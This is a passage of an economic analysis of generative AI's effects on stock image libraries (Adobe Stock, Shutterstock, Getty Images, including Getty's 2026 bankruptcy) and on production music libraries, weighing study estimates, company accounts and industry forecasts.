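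The method also assumes that the AI policy didn't affect the brand searches. A photographer who gave up on tennis balls might have started photographing shopfronts, which would make the loss of traditional pictures look bigger than it was. A check for this gave more weight to brand searches whose pictures least resembled those in the ordinary searches. It reduced the estimated fall in traditional uploads from 20 to 13 per cent, and the estimated fall in the number of artists making them from 22 to 17 per cent.

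If the library was Adobe Stock, some of the earlier images may also have been AI-generated. Stock Performer says Adobe accepted AI images from the summer of 2022 and introduced its labelling rules that December. The study would have counted unlabelled AI images from those months as traditional, exaggerating the later fall in traditional images.

### More sales, but fewer for traditional pictures

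The paper reports that total sales rose by 39 per cent and new images by 78 per cent, but these are raw results of a calculation in logarithms. They convert to rises of 48 and 119 per cent. The table compares the converted figures with those from a newer version of the study, which Goldberg presented at Northwestern University in May 2026. The abstract for that version is in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

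| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The two versions agree on the direction of every change, but the sizes differ too much to rely on a single figure. In the 2026 version, the number of artists grows about half as much and sales grow much more.

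Based on the 2026 figures, searches that used to produce 100 sales would now produce 72 sales of non-AI images and 110 of AI images, or 182 in total. If AI images caused the loss of all 28 non-AI sales, about a quarter of AI sales replaced an existing sale and the rest were additional.

That share depends heavily on how the authors estimate sales. The next table repeats the calculation using their alternative methods. The results are approximate because the calculation treats average changes across many searches as if they came from one large market.

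| Estimate | Total sales | Non-AI sales | AI sales that replaced non-AI ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | +82% | −28% | 25% |
| 2025 version, main estimate | +48% | −32% | 40% |
| 2025 version, compared with the most similar brand searches | +26% | −38% | 60% |
| 2025 version, sales spread over the months after upload | +13% | −34% | 72% |

The estimates for non-AI sales are fairly close together, between 28 and 38 per cent lower. The growth in total sales is much less certain, and so is the claim that AI mostly brought in new business.

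The sales measure is part of the problem. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how many times. In their main estimate, they counted every sold picture as one sale in the month its artist uploaded it. They argued that this was close enough because buyers want pictures nobody else has used, and 73 per cent of the pictures had never sold. But if buyers who used to download the same popular picture began choosing different ones, the measure would rise even if they bought no more. The measure also counts spare pictures that subscribers download but never use.

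### Which pictures lost the most sales

The 2025 version also compares searches by size. Non-AI sales fell by about 38 per cent in searches that had more than 374 images before the policy and by about 23 per cent in smaller ones, although the abstract describes small niche markets as particularly at risk. AI increased total sales by 63 per cent in the smaller markets and 35 per cent in the larger ones.

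The study excluded searches with 10,000 images or more, so even its larger searches were narrow by the library's standards. Photographers who sell pictures for very common searches, such as "office" or "beach", may have had a different experience.

Pictures of people need a signed release from the people shown. Goldberg and Lam thought this might protect photographers, because a generated face could resemble a real person who had never given permission. About 20 per cent of traditional artists left the searches that mostly showed people, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. But their sales fell by about a third in both kinds of search, so the release rule may have kept photographers uploading without protecting their sales.

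### Did the weaker artists leave?

Goldberg thinks competition worked much as it should. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," he says in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). The evidence is that the average quality of new non-AI images rose after the policy.

Quality here means how likely a picture was to sell, so a careful photograph that nobody needed would count as low quality. A program trained on pictures from before the policy predicted which new ones would sell. Given one picture that had sold and one that hadn't, it picked the one that had sold about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

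On this measure the improvement was small. In the 2025 version, the average score for non-AI images rose by 0.12 points from about 49, roughly a quarter of one per cent. The 2026 version puts the increase at 2 per cent. Either increase could happen if slightly more weak sellers than strong ones left, but neither means that most departing sellers were weak.

Goldberg and Lam concluded that some of the artists who left seem to have had a significant share of the market. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares of sales. Among non-AI sellers, the index rose by 539 points from an average of 1,400, which is like going from seven equal sellers to five. It would barely have moved if only people who hardly sold anything had left.

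The timing also makes it doubtful that competition drove out most of the artists who left. In the six months after the announcement, when few AI images had yet appeared in these searches, the number of active non-AI artists fell by about 16 per cent, out of an eventual 22 per cent. Some artists may have stopped uploading in protest, or because they expected to lose sales later. The researchers looked through sellers' forums and found complaints about the policy, but nobody announcing that they were quitting.

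Some artists counted as leaving may have switched to AI. The study counts an artist as active in any month they upload a picture, so a photographer who began uploading only generated images would disappear from the non-AI total. Stock Performer found in 2023 that most of its customers who uploaded AI images to Adobe Stock had either experimented with a few or switched almost completely.

Some artists who stopped uploading may have kept working elsewhere. The data do not cover their other work, so a photographer might have been shooting weddings, selling through Shutterstock or not working. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) found that digital artists who did not use AI posted 21 per cent fewer works on the art site DeviantArt after it introduced a generator, but did not post less on Instagram.

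The study doesn't record earnings either, but the 2026 figures give a rough idea of how the remaining non-AI artists were doing. Their number fell by 29 per cent and their sales by 28 per cent, so the average artist who stayed sold about as many pictures as before. But uploads fell by only 15 per cent, so each artist was uploading about 20 per cent more pictures for the same number of sales. Photographers who pay for models and travel would have earned less after costs. Older pictures could also have lost sales to newer ones, but this wouldn't show up in the study because it counts only sales in the month of upload.

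### Did buyers gain?

The library charged the same for an AI image as for a photograph, so buyers could gain only from better pictures or a wider choice. Sellers of AI images kept the savings from cheaper production, and the library kept its usual share of each sale.

The 2026 version reports that the quality of new images rose by 10 per cent overall. That is good evidence that AI sellers made pictures resembling those that used to sell, but weaker evidence that customers were happier with them. PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025) reported that an in-house designer kept finding AI images on Adobe Stock even after choosing to exclude them. The designer would download one, which Goldberg and Lam would count as a sale, and then discover its unfinished, uncanny edges while editing it.

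The paper's account of variety changed between versions. The 2025 introduction says variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent, but the paper's main measure, based on how widely new pictures differed from a search's earlier average, rose by only about 6 per cent. Variety among non-AI images fell slightly. The 2026 abstract says that AI images are "heavily concentrated" in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, and that the remaining photographers have moved into niches. Buyers looking for unusual pictures may have benefited, while those looking for ordinary ones may only have had more similar pictures to scroll through.

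The study also relies on sellers to label AI images honestly. In the Adobe forum thread *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* ("AI images without labels", 2025), a contributor complained that countless AI images still appeared when buyers filtered them out. If sellers also left AI images unlabeled during the study, the authors counted some of them as photographs, and sales of traditional images fell by more than they estimated.

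### How many AI images Adobe Stock has

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5 per cent of the library, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). By April 2025 his count had reached 313 million, compared with 342 million other images, so AI images made up almost 48 per cent. Adobe disputed the percentage but did not give another in the statement PetaPixel printed.

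Kneschke put the AI share of Adobe Stock's images at 15 per cent in May 2024, according to Shotkit's *Is AI Replacing Stock Photos?* Even if Adobe Stock already had all 342 million of its other images by then, it would have had about 60 million AI images. It therefore added about 250 million more over the following 11 months, most of them after Goldberg and Lam's data end. Their estimates cover the beginning of this growth, when buyers had far fewer AI images to choose from.

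In January and February 2025, Adobe Stock accepted more than 29 million AI images a month. Photographers waited over two months for approval that used to take a few days, and many reported more rejections. One contributor's acceptance rate fell from 95 per cent to 20 per cent or less, and Adobe's usual explanation was that it already had similar images.

In mid-May 2025 Adobe began limiting how many files each contributor could submit. In an email that a contributor posted in *Message about the upload limit* (2025), Adobe said the limit depended on factors including the account's performance and approval rates. The limit capped both weekly submissions and files waiting for review. According to a volunteer adviser in *Decrease in weekly limits and asset uploads* (2025), the limits vary between accounts and Adobe does not publish them.

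The limits apply to photographers as well as AI sellers. In *New submission limits for Adobe Stock contributors* (2025), one newcomer complained that building a collection would take much longer, while another contributor was pleased to have 70 files accepted and only one rejected. Linking the limit to past sales helps established sellers, much as Shutterstock's pay levels do. Goldberg and Lam modelled a market where anyone who could make a picture cheaply was free to add it, and the limit changes that.

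Kneschke's count seems to be the latest available. At the early 2025 rate, AI images would soon have outnumbered the rest, but the limits may have slowed their growth.

### How often AI images sold

Stock Performer reported in May 2023 that 9 per cent of the AI images its customers had added to Adobe Stock since 2022 had sold at least once, compared with 13 per cent of the non-AI images they had added over the same period. The AI images probably sold less often partly because most were only a few months old.

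The AI images that did sell earned well. The average AI image made 17 cents a month, more than four times the average for all files, and each download brought in $1.94, compared with $1.22 for all files. That works out to about one download a year for the average AI image and one every two or three years for the average file. Since 91 per cent of AI images had never sold, a small number must have sold repeatedly. Goldberg and Lam's measure would count each of those images as a single sale.

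The comparison is skewed in favor of AI images because the average for all files includes old ones that had mostly stopped selling. Stock Performer also expected AI earnings to fall as more people uploaded such images. It does not appear to have published newer rates, and the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how an AI image sells now that it competes with hundreds of millions of others.

Adobe (2024) said that contributors' total earnings were at an all-time high because of growth in contributors, submissions and licences. It did not say how much the average contributor earned.

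### Buyers who make their own images

Some customers now generate a picture themselves instead of buying one. If the café owner types a description of a market stall into Firefly, Adobe's image generator, no artist makes a sale, and Goldberg and Lam's data don't record the lost purchase. The effect might appear in their comparison as a fall in sales of ordinary pictures, but they could not separate it from the effect of competition within the library.

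The authors thought this was less likely to matter because customers pay a stock library for reliable sources and clear copyright. Firefly weakens that argument. Adobe says it trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired, and designed it to be safe for commercial use. In June 2026, Schonauer (2026) wrote in *State of the Art* that, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St., Firefly was taking business from Adobe Stock faster than expected.

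Adobe pays contributors a bonus for training Firefly on their work. The September 2026 payment depended partly on how many licences for their files, including AI-generated ones, customers bought in the year to 2 June. A photographer who loses customers to Firefly may therefore also receive a smaller bonus for helping to train it.

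## Getty Images and Shutterstock since image generators arrived

A stock library's sales records leave out customers who generate a picture instead of licensing one, but its revenue falls if enough of them stop buying. Shutterstock and Getty Images, the two largest stock libraries, both publish quarterly results. In the third quarter of 2026, Shutterstock's customers downloaded almost a fifth fewer files than a year earlier, and its content revenue fell by the same proportion. Getty's revenue fell by only 2.5 per cent in the second quarter, but it filed for bankruptcy in October.

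### Shutterstock's shrinking sales

Shutterstock's sales were already falling in the second quarter of 2024, when it had 490,000 subscribers, 12 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Paid downloads fell by 13 per cent to 33.4 million, and revenue from content (pictures, video, music and similar files) fell by 9 per cent to $170.0 million (Shutterstock, 2024).

That July Shutterstock bought Envato, the owner of AudioJungle, for about $250 million. Envato's subscriptions raised content revenue for a while, but by the third quarter of 2025 it was 5 per cent lower than a year before. Shutterstock (2026) reported an 11 per cent fall for the fourth quarter. Content revenue fell by 12, 17 and 19 per cent in the next three quarters.

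The latest figures are in secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing with the American financial regulator. Content revenue was $158.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. Subscribers had fallen from 1,060,000 a year earlier to 890,000, and paid downloads from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. The year-earlier figures match those Shutterstock (2025) published.

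The table divides content revenue by paid downloads. Two of the early 2025 figures are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage changes that Shutterstock (2026) reported a year later. The last column covers a separate part of the business that includes data sales to AI developers.

| Quarter | Content revenue | Paid downloads | Content revenue per download | Data, distribution and services revenue |
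|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | About $202m | 120.9m | About $1.67 | About $40m |
| Q2 2025 | $199.8m | 112.6m | $1.77 | $67.2m |
| Q3 2025 | $194.4m | 111.7m | $1.74 | $65.7m |
| Q1 2026 | $178.1m | 104.1m | $1.71 | $21.0m |
| Q2 2026 | $165.7m | 98.7m | $1.68 | $56.1m |
| Q3 2026 | $158.1m | 90.9m | $1.74 | $15.8m |

Revenue per download was $1.74 in both third quarters, even though customers downloaded 19 per cent fewer files. Microstock sites had the opposite effect in the 2000s, charging far less than the agencies and selling far more pictures.

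### What revenue per download can hide

Revenue per download can fall without a price cut. Shutterstock reported $5.09 per download in the second quarter of 2024, and the figure later dropped to about $1.70 because the count now included downloads by Envato's subscribers, who pay a flat fee for unlimited downloads. Adding them more than tripled the number of downloads. Shutterstock's later quarterly results leave the measure out.

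Subscriptions also tend to keep revenue per download steady when customers leave. Suppose 100 customers each pay $30 a month and download 20 files, so the library earns $1.50 per download. If 20 of them cancel, revenue and downloads both fall by a fifth, and the library still earns $1.50 per download. Revenue per download can also stay flat after a price cut, for example if the library halves its fee and every customer downloads half as many files.

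Other figures make a hidden price cut less likely. In the second quarter of 2026, Shutterstock earned about $105 from each remaining subscriber, up from $101 a year earlier (Shutterstock, 2026). Subscribers averaged about 102 paid downloads each in the third quarter, compared with 105 the year before.

Customers without a long-running subscription cut their spending much more than subscribers did. Shutterstock counts customers as subscribers once they have paid for at least three months in a row, and revenue from them fell by 8 per cent in the second quarter. If all subscriber revenue was content revenue, the company's other content revenue fell from about $92 million to $66 million, or 28 per cent. This would include one-off purchases, new subscriptions and possibly large corporate contracts.

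The average price that people pay for a picture may still have fallen sharply. A café owner who cancels a subscription and uses an image generator may pay almost nothing for each picture, but Shutterstock's accounts don't include that price. Shutterstock now looks like Getty in the early 2000s, which charged more per picture while designers moved to microstock sites such as iStockphoto, where pictures cost a dollar.

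### Why the customers left

Since at least 2024, Shutterstock has attributed its falling content revenue to "weakness in new customer acquisition", which doesn't explain why fewer people signed up. In 2025 Paul Hennessy, then chief executive, mentioned an "evolving competitive landscape" and said the company's unlimited plans now included AI generators for images, video and audio. Some subscribers may have downloaded fewer stock pictures because they were using those tools, but that can't explain why others left.

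Shutterstock also made decisions that could have lost it customers. It spent $48.0 million on sales and marketing in the second quarter of 2026, 16 per cent less than a year earlier. In the same quarter it paid $35 million to settle a consumer protection investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission into how it sold and cancelled subscriptions. If Shutterstock then made cancelling easier, some customers may have left who would otherwise have stayed.

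Those decisions came too late to explain the 9 per cent fall in 2024. Other libraries might explain part of it. After the library that Goldberg and Lam studied admitted AI images, its total sales rose. If that library was Adobe Stock, some of Shutterstock's customers may have gone there. Customers could also use free libraries such as Unsplash, but those existed long before the decline.

Image generators are still the most plausible main cause. They became good enough for ordinary commercial pictures during these years, and the losses grew faster as the generators improved. But Shutterstock's accounts don't show where its former customers now get their pictures, so nobody can use them to calculate AI's share of the losses.

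### Fewer sales for each picture

Photographers on Shutterstock were losing sales per picture well before image generators arrived. The next table extends the earlier calculation for a contributor with 1,000 typical images, and its figures again include some video and music.

| Second quarter of | Images in the library | Paid downloads | Sales per 1,000 images | What customers paid for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
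| 2019 | 280m | 46.6m | 166 | $572 |
| 2020 | 340m | 44.0m | 129 | $467 |
| 2023 | 734m | 38.5m | 52 | $247 |
| 2024 | 837m | 33.4m | 40 | $203 |

If the photographer received 28 per cent throughout, their income for the quarter fell from $160 to $57.

Most of this fall came from growth in the library. If customers had kept downloading 46.6 million files a quarter, the larger library alone would have cut sales per 1,000 images from 166 to 56. Lower downloads cut them further, to 40. Shutterstock does not count AI-generated images, so the library figures include only images made, or at least labelled as made, without AI. Up to 2024, competition from other contributors reduced sales per image on Shutterstock much more than image generators did.

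That balance may have shifted since then. Downloads, which now include Envato's, fell by 19 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even with no new uploads, the average picture would have sold about a fifth less often.

### Editorial and creative pictures at Getty

Getty Images reports revenue separately for editorial pictures (which document real people and events), creative pictures (which illustrate ideas or products), and everything else. Its results therefore show which kinds of picture are maintaining their revenue.

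| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change | Change at constant exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | $88.4m | $96.5m | +9.2% | +7.6% |
| Creative | $130.8m | $127.4m | −2.6% | −4.3% |
| Other | $15.7m | $5.2m | −67% | Not given |
| Total | $234.9m | $229.1m | −2.5% | −4.1% |

Other revenue fell by $10.5 million, more than total revenue did, while editorial and creative sales together grew by about 2 per cent. At this quarter's rate, Getty's annual revenue would be about $916 million, almost exactly what it was in 2023.

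The weakness in creative pictures was mostly at the cheaper end, which includes iStock (formerly iStockphoto), and among advertising agencies. In the company's results (Getty Images, 2026), Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, reported "continued pressure in Agency and iStock e-commerce", while sales to large organisations were growing.

This is the pattern one would expect if customers were switching to AI. An agency that wants a smiling family for a bank's brochure can generate one, but a newspaper that wants a picture of last night's winning goal needs a photographer who was there, because a generated picture would be a fake. Editorial pictures are therefore a separate quality tier, a part of the market set apart by what its buyers need.

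Editorial sales benefited from the timing of events, however. The men's football World Cup began on 11 June 2026 and covered the last 20 days of the quarter, while 2025 had no such tournament. American primary elections also fell in the spring. If these events brought in $8 million that Getty wouldn't earn in an ordinary year, editorial sales would otherwise have been flat. They would still have done better than creative sales, but by less than three percentage points instead of nearly twelve. Getty doesn't report how much it earned from the tournament.

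As at Shutterstock, revenue from regular customers held up best. Annual subscriptions rose from 53.5 to 58.8 per cent of Getty's revenue, so subscription revenue grew by about 7 per cent. The rest of Getty's revenue fell by about 14 per cent, though much of that may be due to the drop in the "other" revenue category.

### Selling pictures to AI developers

Both companies also earn money from AI developers whose systems compete with them. Shutterstock licenses files, along with their descriptions and keywords, for training AI models. It reports this income in a segment called Data, Distribution and Services, which also covers work such as advertising and studio production.

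The segment's revenue rose by 129 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, from about $22 million to $50.1 million. That more than made up for the $17 million fall in Shutterstock's content revenue. Strong growth continued into 2025 and helped Shutterstock reach record annual revenue that year. Total revenue alone could therefore obscure the decline in its main business.

In the third quarter of 2026 the segment brought in $15.8 million, 76 per cent less than a year earlier. Its revenue fell by about $50 million and content revenue fell by $36 million, so the segment accounted for most of the 33 per cent fall in the company's revenue.

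The 76 per cent figure exaggerates the decline, because Shutterstock records income from a data deal when it delivers the metadata. One large delivery can inflate a quarter's income and make the next quarter look weak. The first three quarters of each year give a fairer comparison. The segment earned about $172 million in that period of 2025 and $93 million in 2026, a fall of about 46 per cent.

Shutterstock did not say in these results whether developers were buying less or buying later. Developers may have less reason to come back once they have a copy of the catalogue. A café needs a new picture for each season's menu, but a developer may be able to train several models on the same collection, depending on its contract. If so, much of the growth in 2024 and 2025 came from a one-time sale of pictures that photographers had spent twenty years uploading.

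It is unclear how much of this money reached photographers. Shutterstock reported owing contributors $98.3 million in royalties at the end of June 2026, but did not separate training licences from ordinary ones.

By a rough estimate, a photographer with 1,000 pictures would have received about $54 for the first nine months of 2025 and $29 for the same months of 2026. This assumes that Shutterstock paid out 28 per cent of the segment's revenue, the average share of its total revenue that it paid before 2020, and divided the money equally among the 895 million images and video clips it had in mid-2024. The estimates are probably too high, since the segment includes work that doesn't use contributors' files and the library has probably grown. Developers might also buy only part of the library, in which case some photographers would get more and many would get nothing.

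According to *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (Schrader, 2026), Getty also sells access to its pictures for AI training. It doesn't report this income separately in its quarterly results, although some of it may be in the other revenue that fell by two thirds. It has also agreed to let ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity display its photographs.

Getty is suing Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, for allegedly copying about 12 million Getty pictures for training without paying. In the summer of 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence in California, and a British court was due to hear an appeal in November in a parallel case. If developers can legally train on pictures without a licence, they have much less reason to buy one.

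### The abandoned merger

In January 2025 Getty and Shutterstock agreed to a $3.7 billion merger. They expected it to save $150 million to $200 million a year within three years (Dina, 2026, *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*). Companies often respond to weak sales by cutting duplicated costs, and Shutterstock's content revenue was already falling.

American regulators cleared the deal. In May 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said it would approve it only if Shutterstock sold its editorial business, including the celebrity photo agencies Backgrid and Splash. The regulator thought British media would otherwise have less choice and might face higher prices. Getty refused the condition and ended the agreement on 7 July.

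The condition did not cover the two companies' creative libraries, even though the deal would have put Shutterstock and iStock under one owner. That suggests the regulator thought buyers of ordinary stock pictures would still have enough alternatives. Buyers of news and celebrity pictures have fewer alternatives, which probably also helps keep editorial prices from falling.

Shutterstock lost much of its market value after the deal collapsed. In the second and third quarters of 2026 it wrote off $377 million of goodwill, the amount it had paid for companies above the value of their identifiable assets. It attributed the first write-off to the fall in its value after the end of the merger was announced. It planned to cut another $60 million a year in costs. But it owed only about $273 million at the end of June, and its interest bill was less than $4 million a quarter. It could lose a fifth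 of its content revenue and still pay its lenders.

### Why Getty went bankrupt

Getty had much more debt. On 21 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court considers a plan to reduce its debts. The plan would remove more than $500 million of about $1.46 billion in debt and cancel all 421 million shares (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). The Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development would invest up to $533 million and own the company.

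Getty told the court that it filed for bankruptcy because of three problems outside its ordinary business. Former holders of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, had won more than $200 million in judgments and interest. The merger had failed. Getty's debt payments had reached about $239 million a year, on borrowing it had arranged to last only until the merger closed. It said the trends at iStock and among advertising agencies were "manageable" and would not have led to bankruptcy on their own.

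Getty's accounts mostly support the claim, though the company had an interest in blaming anything except its products. Net interest expense rose from $131 million to $156 million and then to $198 million in the latest 12 months, according to Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11*. Getty's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, minus its capital spending, were $48.4 million in the second quarter, or about $194 million a year at that rate. That would cover $131 million of interest and leave about $60 million before tax, but it would not cover $198 million.

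The merger caused much of the increase. Getty had borrowed $628.4 million at 10.5 per cent to help pay for it. The loan cost about $16.5 million a quarter, roughly four fifths of the rise in Getty's quarterly interest expense. Getty earned some interest on the money while waiting for the deal to close, and it repaid the loan in July. By then it had also spent about $60 million on the merger.

The warrant cases also reduced Getty's cash. In April it paid $110.9 million to settle one judgment, partly with borrowed money, and recovered $31.5 million from insurers. At the end of June it had $51.6 million in cash. Four weeks later a New York judge awarded other warrant holders $67.8 million plus interest, and Getty appealed. By comparison, creative sales in the second quarter were $3.4 million lower than a year earlier.

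Stout reached a similar conclusion, that AI was hurting the cheap end of Getty's business but debt caused the bankruptcy. AI may have contributed indirectly, though. Getty refinanced its debt in 2025 at higher rates. By 2026 it was paying 14 per cent on $264.7 million of unsecured notes, compared with 9.75 per cent on the $5.3 million left from an older issue. Lenders who expected image generators to shrink Getty's sales would have asked for higher interest. Fear of AI may also have made a merger look more urgent. The accounts can't show how much either effect mattered.

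The family and Koch are investing hundreds of millions of dollars of their own money, which is some evidence that Getty's business can survive. But they may be getting the company cheaply. A group of shareholders asked the judge not to give final approval to a $143 million bankruptcy loan. Law360's *Getty Investors Say Ch. 11 Loan Locks In Insider Takeover* reports their argument that the arrangement would hand over control of the business and leave small investors with nothing.

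Getty Images' photographers are in a better position than its shareholders. The company promised in *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026) that contributors would not be affected, and told them by email that royalty rates would stay the same and that October's payments would arrive by the 30th. Shutterstock is not bankrupt, but its contributors have probably lost more income this year than Getty's, because they are paid from sales that fell by almost a fifth.

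As of 5 December 2026, the court was due to consider Getty's plan at a hearing on 14 December. Lenders holding about 90 per cent of the secured debt and 83 per cent of the unsecured notes had agreed to vote for it. If the court approves the plan, Getty will become a private company and stop filing public accounts, so outsiders will no longer be able to compare its editorial and creative sales.

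## AI-generated music and the production libraries

Music generators such as Suno and Udio turn a written description into a finished recording in a minute or two. Library composers already work from similar descriptions. In Billboard's *Production Libraries Are Licensing to AI Companies*, the composer Henry Phipps described a recent request for reality television music with "a bunch of adjectives" and said such a brief "feels like a prompt".

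### What a generator can replace

A café owner making an online video, a clothes shop that plays music all day, or a producer who needs something quiet beneath an interview can use a generated track unedited. Many tracks would suit each of these jobs, and few people will listen closely. In CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), the consultancy PMP Strategy judged generated music already good enough for such uses. It expected generators to spread more slowly to a game's main theme or the central music of a series, and it thought big productions would keep hiring famous composers.

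Price is no obstacle to using AI-generated music. In 2025 Suno's cheapest paid plan cost $10 a month for up to about 500 songs, or two cents each. Only paying subscribers could use their songs commercially. The £70 that a British producer pays for one library track would have bought about nine months of that plan.

Licence terms are more of a problem, and they vary. PMP Strategy noted that another generator, Boomy, kept the copyright in every song and gave the user 80 per cent of the streaming royalties. Users could put a Boomy song in a podcast or a social media advertisement, but could use it in other videos only if those were non-commercial.

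The record companies' lawsuits have also changed what users can do with the songs they generate. Udio stopped letting users download their songs in October 2025, when it settled with Universal Music. Suno settled with Warner Music a month later, and the law firm CMS (2025) reported that Suno would train future models on Warner's catalogue and introduce paid downloads. A newer company, Klay Vision, avoided a lawsuit and settlement by signing training licences with all three major labels, according to Semafor's *Major music studios strike licensing deals with AI firms* (2025).

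Downloads matter because an editor has to fit the music to the picture. If the director cuts four seconds from a scene, the music has to be four seconds shorter too, and the editor may want to remove the drums while somebody is speaking. Libraries help by supplying several lengths of a track and its stems, which are separate recordings of each group of instruments. Venable (2026), an American law firm, lists downloadable files, stems, editability and commercial warranties among professional users' needs. Generators have begun to offer stems and editing tools, which narrows the technical gap, but an editor still can't fit a song to the picture if the app doesn't allow downloads.

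Ownership is a problem for some buyers of AI-generated music. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a person who only writes prompts is not the author of the output. An advertiser who used a track made this way as a jingle might be unable to stop a competitor from using it too. A café owner loses nothing, because customers of most libraries never owned the music they used.

The lack of an author affects libraries' royalties. The American societies ASCAP and BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN announced in October 2025 that they would register songs made partly with AI, but not songs made entirely with it. A library that gives tracks to television producers for free and relies on broadcast royalties can't collect those royalties on a fully generated track.

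AI-generated music also carries a risk of lawsuits. Macfarlanes' *SpotifAI AI-generated music and the unsettled legal landscape* notes that no American court had issued a final decision on the main copyright questions about AI music. Record companies had sued the developers rather than the people using the songs, which may mean that developers would be liable, but the courts have not settled that either. A café owner can accept this uncertainty, but a studio that sells a series around the world will want a warranty, a promise from the supplier that the music is free of other people's claims. Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* (2025) describes guidance Netflix published in September 2025, which separates low-risk uses of AI from those that need approval.

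The same thirty seconds of AI-generated piano music could be usable in a wedding video and unacceptable in a television drama, even if both audiences liked it equally.

### Uploads and listening on Deezer

The best public figures on AI music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has scanned new music for AI-generated tracks since early 2025. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of everything delivered (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). They accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

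Even that small share overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning somebody had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. Deezer does not pay for the fraudulent streams it detects. If the proportion was the same in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could have been as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

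This music may have more listeners on other services, because Deezer leaves it out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer's figures also cover only fully generated tracks. Its chief executive told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a figure for July 2026 that covers any use of AI, so it is not comparable with Deezer's.

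Deezer also reports that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026 already had a fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Yet 74 per cent of the streaming users in its survey thought they had none.

However, if each new subscriber had saved 500 tracks and the AI ones were spread among them at random, only about one track in 600 would have to be AI-generated for 57 per cent of subscribers to have at least one. Many people have AI music in their collections but don't listen to much of it.

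### Video makers and library revenues

Streaming figures are weak evidence about libraries' customers, who choose music for a video rather than for themselves. The survey of video makers and musicians mentioned earlier is more relevant. Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026) reports that 32.7 per cent of 1,003 respondents "have used AI-generated music as the final audio track in published content".

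The wording covers anyone who has done it once, so the figure can't show how many tracks AI supplied. In a separate question, a smaller share, 19 per cent, reported using generative AI tools to find or create music for video. The respondents also weren't typical library customers, because 92.2 per cent put their own original music into videos in some form. Without AI, some of them would have written a tune or taken a free one from YouTube. The survey shows that AI music has become an ordinary choice among people who make videos, but not how many sales the libraries have lost to it.

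Production libraries have not clearly lost revenue so far. Epidemic Sound, which competes for the same video makers through subscriptions, was still growing in the first half of 2026. SourceAudio, an American platform that hosts more than 3,000 catalogues, grew its revenue by 57 per cent between 2021 and 2024, and by July 2025 it had passed its 2024 total (Music Business Worldwide's *‘We’re building the market-making infrastructure for the music business’* (2025)). Some of the 2025 increase came from AI developers.

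Neither company represents the rest of the trade well, since both were taking business from older ways of licensing music. MIDiA Research valued production music at about $1 billion in 2022, according to Billboard, somewhat less than the Production Music Association's estimate for 2017. The two estimates may define the market differently, but they suggest it was not growing much before AI music generators arrived. There seems to be no comparable total for later years.

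### CISAC's forecast for 2028

The most widely quoted prediction is that composers and songwriters could lose 24 per cent of their income by 2028, or €4 billion a year. The total loss over five years would be €10 billion. CISAC, which represents the rights societies and campaigns for stronger protection of creators, commissioned the prediction.

PMP Strategy projected the societies' past collections to 2028 as if generators did not exist, then subtracted a percentage for each type of use. It based the percentages on interviews and workshops with more than 50 professionals, according to Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators*. Nobody had measured these percentages, so the forecast is a careful summary of what people in the industry expected in 2024. It also assumes that the law will not change.

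The 24 per cent loss is relative to a future without AI. If €4 billion is 24 per cent of the projected total, that total is about €16.7 billion, which would leave €12.7 billion. The societies collected roughly €12.6 billion for music in 2024, based on Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024*, so CISAC was in effect forecasting that income would stop growing for four years. That would still hurt composers, because prices rise and more people would share the same money.

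The forecast counts only what rights societies collect. It leaves out synchronisation fees and buyouts, so it doesn't cover what a composer earns from selling to Epidemic Sound.

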